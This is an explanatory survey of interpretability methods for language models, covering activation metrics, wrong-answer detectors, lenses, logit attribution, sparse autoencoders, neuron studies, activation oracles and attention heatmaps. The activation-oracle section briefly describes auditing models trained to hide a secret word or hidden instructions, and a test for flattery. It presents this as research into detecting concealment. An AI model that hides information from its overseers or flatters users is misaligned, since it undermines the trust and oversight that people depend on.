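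The damage wasn't specific to reasoning either. In one example, shrinking 91 of 2,048 vectors, chosen for their length, reduced the text to fragments and repeated dollar signs. Shrinking 271 random vectors also garbled the text, but the model still reached the correct answer of $120. Long vectors evidently matter for producing coherent text, which every written answer requires. In Hu and colleagues' terms, the experiment establishes the causal relevance of these vectors but not their causal role.

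### Sparser vectors on harder inputs

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* that the last layer's vector at the final token of the prompt grows sparser as inputs become harder or less familiar. Sparsity rose with more difficult mathematics, more answer options, passages that contradict what the model has learned, and longer contexts. Contradictory passages raised top-5-percent energy by about 0.06 and Hoyer sparsity by about 0.04. Adding answer options also lengthens the prompt, so this test doesn't fully separate difficulty from length.

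Sparsity tracks difficulty clearly in averages over many inputs but only weakly for single inputs. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems in five difficulty levels, sparsity had a correlation above 0.89 with difficulty. This must refer to the averages for each level, since Jin and colleagues describe the effect as noisy on individual examples. On 10,000 problems from a larger collection, the probability of a relationship this strong arising by chance was below 10⁻¹¹⁷. In a sample that large, though, a correlation of about 0.22 would be enough to produce that probability, and it would account for only 5 percent of the variation between problems.

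One of their metrics for this single vector is called "effective rank", but it can't be either version in the table above, because a single vector has only one singular value and so its effective rank would always be 1. They report values around half the number of dimensions, which would fit the same entropy formula applied to the vector's squared entries.

To see where the pattern comes from, Jin and colleagues trained small transformers on invented facts connected by logical rules. In the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, top-5-percent energy was 29.6 percent for memorised facts, 29.8 percent for new combinations of familiar rules and 30.1 percent for unfamiliar ones. The smaller models had no clear trend. The differences are slight, and a vector of normally distributed random numbers would score about 28 percent, so none of these vectors is sparse in an absolute sense. During training,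 the figure rose from about 27.5 to 31.8 percent, then fell to 27.8 percent while accuracy stayed high. Jin and colleagues conclude that a model first relies on a few dimensions and later spreads well-learned material over more of them, so unfamiliar inputs remain sparser.

They also used sparsity to choose worked examples for a prompt, matching the examples' difficulty to the question's. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 76.6 percent, compared with 75.2 percent for an existing method of choosing examples, a difference of seven problems out of 500.

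### Profiles of whole models

Chakraborty and colleagues profile whole models using output entropy, effective rank and a similar measure, the participation ratio. The latter is (Σ σ²)² / Σ σ⁴, which is 1.22 for the four-token example. They ran eight open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 100 texts, cut off at lengths from 20 to 150 tokens. For each model they kept the lowest average entropy, the highest effective rank and the highest participation ratio.

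Models with similar test scores can have quite different profiles. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B do about equally well on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but Qwen-3B's vectors occupy far fewer directions. The meaning of such a difference is less clear. The three measures' correlations with scores on three standard benchmarks ranged from −0.32 to −0.75, and only one of the nine was statistically significant, even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

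Larger models had lower entropy. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, entropy had a correlation of −0.80 with accuracy, which shrank to −0.29 after Chakraborty and colleagues controlled for model size. Using the lowest effective rank instead of the highest also reversed the order of the models. A profile therefore describes a model under one measurement procedure, and it can't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

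Sparsity can also describe a whole model. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) measures the largest share of activations in the MLP blocks that can be set to zero, starting with the smallest, while the model keeps 99 percent of its original accuracy. Larger models generally tolerated a larger share, and their activations also had a lower effective rank relative to their width. The share varied considerably between tasks, so even this measure depends on the task as well as the model.

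Rank can also help diagnose training. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, tracked effective rank alongside stable rank, which is Σ σ² divided by the largest σ² and is highly sensitive to one dominant direction. In 1,106 of 4,084 small networks, the vectors in at least one layer stayed along a single direction, and fewer than 1 percent of these networks reached a low error. Of the 187 networks that collapsed to a low rank and then recovered, 83 percent reached a low error.

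### Detecting wrong answers

If activation metrics are informative about single outputs, they should help identify wrong ones. Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Output probabilities are the natural baseline because the model already computes them.

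*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) makes this comparison for the small model Qwen-2.5-1.5B, using 1,999 question-and-answer pairs from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The detector multiplies the answer's hidden state by a direction associated with correctness. It needs 50 examples to find that direction, so it isn't quite training-free. It reached an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model assigned to the answer, but it would still rank a wrong answer above a correct one about three times in ten.

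Attention entropy needs no such examples. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that it separates correct from false answers in HaluEval-QA with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941 across three models. EigenScore, which measures how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers, performed at chance. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.50, at or below chance, for output probabilities on HaluEval and a second benchmark.

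Attention entropy has a much higher figure, but the two papers don't form a controlled comparison. There is also reason to doubt that figure because it comes from the first layer, where little of the processing needed to tell whether an answer is true has happened. ChatGPT wrote the false answers in HaluEval-QA, so they may differ from the correct ones in length or style, and attention entropy tends to rise with text length. A detector that relies on such differences would do worse on a model's own mistakes.

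In a related test of the norm, Zhang and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and picked the one with the strongest peaks in its norms. They compared this with a method that weights answers by confidence, calculated from output probabilities, on seven benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B, picking by norm did better on five, tied on one and did worse on one. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it did better on three, tied on two and did worse on two.

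Some mistakes may be hard to detect with any of these measurements. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides false answers into those that draw on real associations the model has learned about a subject and those that don't. Detectors based on hidden states were significantly worse at catching the first kind, probably because the model retrieves related knowledge in much the same way as when it answers correctly.

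The norm, sparsity, cosine similarity and attention entropy can all be computed at the token where the model chose its next word, so they can describe that single choice. Sparsity's link to difficulty, though, is reliable only in averages over many prompts. Matrix entropy, effective rank and CKA have no meaningful value for a single token. They describe a passage or a model on a particular dataset, depending on what they are computed over. Even the single-token metrics don't show what the vector contains. For example, (4, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 4) have the same norm and sparsity but are nonzero in different positions, and a model could turn them into different words.

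## Reading activations as words and as learned features

The logit lens converts a residual vector from a middle layer into logits, as the model does with its final vector. The resulting ranked list of words indicates something about the vector's content, which its length and sparsity can't do. Many variants now exist, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) uses "lens" loosely for methods that turn activations into something people can partly read, usually probabilities over tokens.

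### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

For a residual vector h from a middle layer, the logit lens computes

softmax(W_U norm(h))

where norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is its unembedding matrix. Repeating this at every layer shows how the ranking develops. Suppose the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, continues "Data visualization empowers" with "users". The lens might rank "users" 900th after layer 4, 12th after layer 7 and first from layer 9 onwards, so the final answer first leads at layer 9. It is tempting to call this the point of decision, but the lens shows only what the model would output if it skipped the remaining layers. Those layers still run, and on another prompt they might replace the word that led at layer 9.

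In early layers, the logit lens mostly produces nonsense because it assumes that a direction has the same meaning in every layer as in the last one, which is often not true near the input. The tuned lens corrects for the difference by learning a matrix A and a vector b for each layer and computing softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b)). Training adjusts A and b to match the lens's probabilities to the model's final probabilities as closely as possible over a large body of text, without changing the model. This makes earlier layers more readable, but the tuned lens, like a probe, can learn to use any information that helps predict the final output, even if the later layers ignore it.

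Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which bases its correction on cause and effect. The method calculates the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how a tiny change to a vector in one layer would alter the final layer's vectors at the same position and all later ones. Averaging the Jacobian over positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix J per layer. For an activation h, the lens computes softmax(W_U norm(Jh)). The top words are those that the activation tends to make the model produce now or later, averaged over many contexts.

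For example, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The words "halfway" and "done" appeared in the readouts from the middle layers, although neither was in the prompt or the answer. In the last few layers, the readouts switched to the next token. Readouts from roughly the first third of the model were still noise. The basic lens is also limited to concepts that have a single token. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) describe a refinement that sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each and gives little weight to clusters with poor readouts. This version found the intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning more reliably.

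Even a J-lens readout doesn't show that the model used a concept on a particular prompt, because J is an average over other prompts. Testing this requires changing the activation. A researcher can measure how much of the activation lies along the J-lens vectors for two words, then swap the two amounts and leave the rest unchanged. If swapping "France" and "China" in a middle layer makes the model name Beijing instead of Paris, the model used that part of the activation to choose the city.

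The Anthropic researchers also suppressed the part of the activations that a small number of J-lens vectors could express. The model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The words in the readout therefore correspond to something the model needs for some tasks, but the lens misses much of its other processing.

### Splitting a logit into direct shares

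The logit lens reads everything that the layers have added to the residual stream so far. Direct logit attribution reads off each component's own term in the final logit. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, write a component's share as

I(c) = c · d, with d = (w / s) ⊙ (u − ū)

Here c is the vector the component added at the last position, u is the unembedding vector of the chosen token, and ū is the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary. The final normalisation divides the stream by s and multiplies its entries by the learned weights w, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Subtracting ū removes any change that is equal across all tokens' logits, since such a change doesn't affect the softmax output. The scale s depends on all the components together, so the method fixes it at its value from the recorded forward pass.

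Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, and four components have written to it, giving a final vector of (7, 1). The normalisation here divides by the root mean square of the entries, √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, and all the weights w are 1. The unembedding vectors are (3, 1) for "users" and (1, 2) for a rival, "people". Comparing two tokens serves the same purpose as subtracting a vocabulary average and is simpler here.

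| Component | Vector added | Share of "users" | Share of "people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Head A | (4, −1) | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Head B | (−1, 1) | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| MLP | (3, −1) | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 4.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

A lead of 2.6 makes "users" about 13 times as likely as "people". Head A contributes most of that lead and head B reduces it. The embedding raises both words equally, so it has no direct effect on the choice.

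These shares are exact, but they don't predict what happens when a component is removed. Removing head A leaves (3, 2), whose root mean square is only 2.55, so the remaining components are larger after normalisation than they were before the removal. "Users" still leads by 1.57, a drop of about 1.0, although head A's share was 1.8. In a real model, removing the head would also change the outputs of later layers.

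Chen and colleagues found a useful sign of this gap between share and effect. They extended the split backwards through GPT-2, so that a component also gets credit for what it passes to later ones. They tested sentences of the form "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that occurs once. Components in the first layer received high credit both on these sentences and on control sentences without the task, much as a constant would. The components that earlier interventions had identified as causes lost most of their credit on the controls. Comparing a prompt with a matched control is therefore an easy way to find shares that have little to do with the task, but only an ablation measures the effect itself.

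### Sparse autoencoders

Lenses and logit shares describe activations in the model's own vocabulary, which has no token for many of the things a network might represent. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a vocabulary of its own from a large collection of activations. Its entries, the features, usually far outnumber the activation's dimensions. For an activation x, the encoder computes the strength of each feature, and the decoder adds up the features to rebuild the activation:

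fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is either inactive or has a positive strength fᵢ. The encoder vector wᵢ determines when feature i is active, and the decoder vector dᵢ is what the feature adds. The offsets b and cᵢ are also learned. Training minimises a loss such as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Another design, TopK, keeps only the k strongest features for each input, so it needs no activity penalty.

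Suppose x is (4, 3, 0, 0), b is zero and two features are active. One has strength 2 and direction (1, 0, 0, 0), and the other has strength 3 and direction (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). The reconstruction x̂ is (3.8, 2.4, 0, 0). The metrics for this input are the number of active features (2), their strengths (2 and 3, or 40 and 60 percent of the total) and the squared reconstruction error (0.4, or 1.6 percent of the activation's squared length). An explanation based on features leaves out whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. To see how much this matters, researchers replace x with x̂ in the model and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

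Some features never become active. Wang and colleagues call a feature dead if it stays inactive over 10 million tokens, and they found more dead features where the activations had a lower effective rank. Features usually start training in random directions, many of which attention outputs rarely occupy. Starting them in directions that the outputs do occupy and using a different optimiser cut the share of dead features from 87 percent to below 1 percent in an SAE with a million features.

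### Whether a feature has one meaning

The decoder gives each feature a direction but no name, so a language model usually reads some texts on which the feature is strongly active and writes a description, such as "references to Socrates". If the feature is also active on mentions of Los Angeles, a small sample of texts may not include any, and a researcher who relied on the description would misread every later activation caused by a mention of the city.

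*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tests the descriptions with a ranking task. A second language model sees three texts on which a feature has low, medium and high activation, and must rank them by activation using only the feature's description. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. Zhang and Wang sampled more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs and grouped them by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation strength. Accuracy was 61.8 percent for the most dominant quarter and 64.1 percent for the rest.

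Zhang and Wang present this as hidden polysemanticity (having several unrelated meanings) in the features that matter most. But the gap is small, and two of the seven SAE designs showed no significant difference. The gap was widest in a design called BatchTopK, at 61.5 percent for the most dominant quarter of features and 69.9 percent for the least dominant. The overall error rate arguably matters more to anyone reading feature labels, since more than a third of the rankings were wrong in both groups. Some of those errors may come from poor descriptions or a poor judge rather than from features with mixed meanings. But the same pattern appeared in 210 SAEs trained on artificial data, where the true concepts were known and no language model did the judging.

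Dominant features were also more often redundant, meaning that another feature had nearly the same decoder vector. In the median SAE, they had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. Zhang and Wang describe one pair in an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M. One feature was active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "my" and "whose". The first had 316 activations and the second had 57, but only seven coincided. Labels based on when the features were active would therefore differ, even though the features had similar effects. Adding either decoder vector to the model, on prompts where both features were inactive, raised the logit of "aim" by a similar amount (0.56 and 0.61 on average).

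Experiments of this kind show that the model responds to a direction supplied by researchers. To test whether the model used a feature on a given prompt, a researcher has to reduce or remove it where it occurs naturally and check the output. Adding a direction can also mislead, because a vector's effect at one strength doesn't reliably show what it means at another. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one.

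### The case for reading neurons

SAEs became popular because individual neurons, the entries of an MLP's intermediate vector, seemed uninterpretable. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that was active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

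Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who helped find some of the early examples, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field misread them. InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata found that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, 7 percent had two related jobs and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

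The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as a single idea that expanded into related ones, but acknowledges that a stricter auditor could count two or three, and that the figure also depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising a report in MIT Technology Review.

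*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, provides firmer measurements from a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge using a description could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which made the judge's task much easier than ranking three degrees of activation.

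Tigges and colleagues also removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a language model had guessed from the neuron's description. This undid 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The result is evidence that the description is accurate and that the neuron affects the model's predictions, though only where the neuron is strongly active.

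An explanation can be hard to read even when each neuron in it is readable, because a model may need a great many neurons at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 percent. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that tracing an output to neurons gave as sparse an account as tracing it to SAE features.

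*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, examines what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. An active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and the J-lens can turn that vector into words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it added the token "John". An automated description based on inputs didn't mention the name.

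In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This is good evidence that outputs are simpler than inputs, but some ambiguity remains. For example, an observer can't tell which John the text is about just from knowing that the "John" neuron was active.

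Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off to test whether the model used them. They usually had to switch off many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A single neuron can therefore contribute to an answer without being necessary for it. In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that adding neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

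### Asking another model

An activation oracle replaces lists of words or features with answers to questions. It is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input, alongside a question in plain English such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study and put one placeholder token in the prompt for each activation vector. After the second layer, they change the residual vector h at each placeholder to

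h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

where v is the activation to interpret. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from any layer arrive at a suitable size. It also means that the oracle sees only the direction of v, and any information in its norm is lost.

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In each example, the oracle answered a question about hidden instructions given to the model, answered a yes-or-no question about a text, or predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the place the activations came from. Training took 10 hours on one high-end GPU for an 8-billion-parameter model.

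Checking an oracle is difficult because nobody knows the correct description of most activations. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used models with known secrets, including 20 that other researchers had trained to give hints about a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best competing method that used the model's internals.

An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason, by reconstructing the text from the activations and then guessing the answer from that text, as any language model could. To make such guessing harder, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, cut a model's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second part from activations in the first. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the first part's text alone.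 They also recommend comparing oracles with a model that reads only the text. Asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last token's activation and 2.10 from the activations of the last 50 tokens, which beat the text-only comparison.

Oracles tend to answer even when they have little evidence, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that their stated confidence is almost useless for predicting whether they are right. Agreement among repeated answers is a better indicator. On the secret-word task, the initial accuracy was 46.6 percent. Bauer and colleagues then sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed. Accuracy in those cases was 94.3 percent, but they made up only 19.4 percent of the total.

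A negative answer is weak evidence too. In one test for flattery by Bauer and colleagues, the original oracle from Karvonen and colleagues was right half the time, no better than chance, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. Its relative scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts even though the activation may contain them.

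All these checks test whether the oracle's answer is true of the activation or of the model it came from, but they don't show that the model used the information at that point. If an oracle reads the secret word "moon" from an activation, a researcher would still have to remove or replace the corresponding part of that activation and see whether the model's hints change.

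## How an attention heatmap is made

A full recording of attention weights has four indices: layer, head, query position and key position. A heatmap can show at most two, so whoever draws it must fix the others or average over them. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so even a short prompt gives 144 square tables of weights to choose from.

A small example shows how much the choices matter. Suppose a model has two layers with one head each and reads three tokens. Each row below gives one token's attention weights on tokens 1, 2 and 3.

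| Attending token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 |

The model predicts the next word at token 3, so a simple heatmap shows that token's row in the last layer. Token 2 is darkest there, with a weight of 0.7. In layer 1, token 3 would be darkest. Averaging the two layers gives weights of 0.15, 0.45 and 0.40 for tokens 1, 2 and 3, so token 2 is only slightly darker than token 3.

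### Which row to read

A heatmap for a generated word should use the row of the position just before it, where the model predicts the word. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text and treat image patches as tokens. They used the row of the token that marks the start of the answer. A longer answer has one row for each generated token. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) averages these rows, so its maps describe the whole answer rather than any single word. Many classifiers have an extra classification token whose final vector determines the class, and heatmaps for these models usually use that token's row.

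The meaning of a row can change with depth. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) examined a German-to-English translation model that had just written "a" and was about to write "student". Early layers attended mostly to "ein" (a), and later layers to "Schüler" (student). They also used the largest weight in each row to match words across the two languages. When they assigned each row to the word the model was about to write, the error rate was 47.7 percent in the best layer. Assigning it to the word the model had just written reduced the error rate to 29.8 percent in the best layer, which was an early one.

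### Which heads and layers to show

Heads in the same layer often attend to different things. *Mind What Matters for Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from layer 6 of the model Qwen3-VL-2B, where one head highlights the region relevant to the question and several others highlight irrelevant areas. Averaging the heads reduces the weights from the useful one. If it gives a patch a weight of 0.8 and three others give it 0, the average is 0.2.

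Choosing a head avoids the dilution but makes the heatmap depend on the selection rule. *Mind What Matters for Reasoning* keeps heads that attend strongly enough to the image and to a target region known in advance. *Attention Alignment*, which compares models with human eye movements, picks one of the model Molmo's 784 heads by how well its maps match where people looked. It scores each chosen head on images not used to choose it, so the match isn't limited to the selection images. Still, the heatmap looks sensible partly because the head was chosen to make it so. In one task, Molmo's two best heads differed by less than 0.001 in their correlation with human gaze, so the choice between them was close to arbitrary.

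Averaging attention over heads and layers often works well for locating an object. *Token-Based Affordance Grounding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that averaging over all heads and layers located the part of an object that a person would use for an action better than selected heads or layers did. Zhang and colleagues used heatmaps to crop an image around the likely subject of a question, then gave the model both the crop and the original. On questions about text in images, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 rose from 47.8 percent to 55.2 percent with a map from one selected layer and to 55.5 percent with an average over layers. For InstructBLIP, the selected layer was one point better than the average. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) uses an approach between selection and plain averaging, giving more weight to heads that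 attend more strongly to the image.

The layer a map is taken from also matters. *Constructive Distortion* (2025) reports that maps from layer 15 onwards in LLaVA-1.5-7B were consistently centred on the relevant object. But all these results concern whether a map highlights the right region, which it can do without showing what caused the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that their models attended to the correct region about as strongly when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly.

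### Dropping tokens and dividing by a baseline

Language models often give most of a row's weight to the first token, which is called an attention sink. If a row is 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the heatmap has one dark token and three almost blank ones. Dropping the first token and rescaling the rest gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which looks like a clear preference, although these three tokens together received only a tenth of the head's attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so heads copy little from it. That is a good reason to drop it, but the reader still needs to know how much weight the heatmap leaves out.

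Some image patches can attract attention whatever the question is. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues run the model again with the instruction "Write a general description of the image" and divide the original map by the new one. Suppose a background patch has a weight of 0.10 in both runs, while a street sign has 0.02 for the question and 0.005 for the general description. The ratios are 1 and 4, so the sign is brighter than the background patch in the relative map, even though the model gave the background patch five times as much weight when answering the question. The relative map shows how the question changed the model's attention, which is often more interesting than how much attention each patch received.

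### Colours and enlargement

Plotting software often rescales each map so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. The nearly even row 0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 and the very uneven row 0.50, 0.25, 0.25, 0 then both become 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, so their heatmaps look identical.

*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends using one colour scale for a whole set of maps, so that equal colours mean equal values. It caps the scale at the 99th percentile, because a single extreme value would otherwise make everything else look pale. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, makes the same point about gradient maps, which can look like a single bright pixel if outliers aren't clipped. However, clipping makes all values above the limit look the same.

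For an image, the software also has to match each weight to its position. A common vision transformer cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 16 × 16 pixel patches, which gives 196 weights, excluding the classification token. The software arranges them in a 14 × 14 grid and enlarges it to cover the image. Nearest-neighbour enlargement gives each patch a single colour, so the squares remain visible. Bilinear enlargement, which *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) uses, blends the colours of neighbouring patches. The result is smoother and may seem to follow an object's outline, but it still contains only 196 measurements for about 50,000 pixels.

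Some vision-language models compress the patches into a smaller number of image tokens, so an image token no longer corresponds to one place in the image. For these models, Zhang and colleagues score each patch by multiplying the answer's attention to each image token by that token's attention to the patch, then adding up the products. If the answer's attention to an image token is 0.6 and that token's attention to a patch is 0.5, the token adds 0.3 to the patch's score.

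### Rollout and attention flow

The same multiplication can trace attention through all the layers of a model. This takes into account the mixing of tokens in earlier layers, which the raw last-layer map leaves out. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways to trace last-layer attention back to the input, called rollout and attention flow.

Rollout starts by averaging the heads in each layer to get one table of weights, W. To allow for the residual stream, it mixes W with the identity matrix I, in which every token attends only to itself:

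A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

It then multiplies the tables of all L layers, with the last layer on the left:

R = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

Each entry of R adds up every path from an input token to a final position, and the value of a path is the product of the weights along it. In the three-token example, token 3's row in layer 2 becomes 0.05, 0.35 and 0.6 after mixing. The rows of layer 1 become (1, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The rollout scores for token 3 are therefore

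- token 1: 0.05 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.1975
- token 2: 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3225
- token 3: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

Token 3 now leads, whereas token 2 led in the raw map. This lead depends on the equal split between W and I. Without the identity matrix, the scores would be 0.49, 0.39 and 0.12, and token 1 would lead. Attention and the residual stream need not contribute equally in the model. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) revises how rollout treats the residual stream. Averaged over many texts, the revised version matched the measured influence of tokens much better than rollout with a fixed split.

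Attention flow uses the same mixed tables but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. An input token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the final position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the path from token 3 through token 2 to token 1 carries 0.25, the smaller of 0.35 and 0.25. Adding the other two paths, which carry 0.05 and 0.1, gives token 1 a score of 0.40. Tokens 2 and 3 score 0.45 and 0.60. The scores don't sum to 1 because the method calculates each one separately, and they are closer together than the rollout scores. Attention flow is also much slower than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that making the text ten times as long multiplies the computation by 100 for rollout and by 10,000 for attention flow.

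In Abnar and Zuidema's small test model, both methods matched the effect of blanking out each word more closely than raw last-layer weights did. That model had no causal mask, and they warned that in models with one, both maps would be biased towards early tokens. This is because token 1 can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it on the way back through the layers stays there. In the example, adding one more layer with the same weights as layer 2 puts token 1 in the lead with 0.36. With ten copies of layer 2 instead of one, its share would be 0.97. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that in attention-only models with a causal mask, accumulated attention converges on the first token as depth grows, regardless of the text's content. Abnar and Zuidema suggest adjusting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

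The rows of a deep rollout can also become nearly the same. To measure this, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, calculate half the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of two rows, and take the largest value over all pairs of rows in R. In the three-token example, this value is 0.80. When it is close to 0, the heatmap looks nearly the same whichever output position the reader selects. In models that Biccari and colleagues trained to predict age from blood measurements and similar data, the rows became more alike with depth. They point out that multiplying attention tables can produce this similarity by itself, so it is not evidence of learning. They treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads, because it leaves out the value vectors, the normalisation and the MLPs.

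### Weighting by what the head copies

Kobayashi and colleagues include the value vectors, which the raw map leaves out. They replace the attention weight α with the length ‖αf(x)‖, where f(x) is the token's vector x transformed by the head's value and output matrices. Suppose that in layer 2 of the example, f(x) has lengths of 5, 0.1 and 2 for the three tokens. Multiplying by the weights 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 gives 0.5, 0.07 and 0.4. Token 1 is now the darkest, and token 2, which was the darkest in the raw map, is barely visible.

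The correction is large in real models too. In BERT, a language model that reads whole passages, many heads give very large weights to the tokens that separate passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors copied from these tokens were short and tended to be shorter where the weights were larger (a correlation of −0.69). Frequent words also had shorter vectors, although their attention weights were no lower than those of rare words. In the translation model, using lengths instead of weights reduced the best layer's word-matching error from 29.8 to 25.0 percent.

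To combine several heads, the method adds their vectors and then measures the length of the sum. If one head adds (1, 0) for a token and another adds (−1, 0), their joint contribution is zero, even though averaging their attention weights would show a strong link.

However, a vector's length doesn't indicate its direction, and two long vectors from different tokens can cancel each other. Length also doesn't show whether later layers use what the head copied. The original method ignores the residual stream as well. Goro Kobayashi's page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language research, describes a follow-up study that added the residual stream and layer normalisation to the analysis. The study found that the mixing of tokens by attention influences the vectors less than researchers had assumed.

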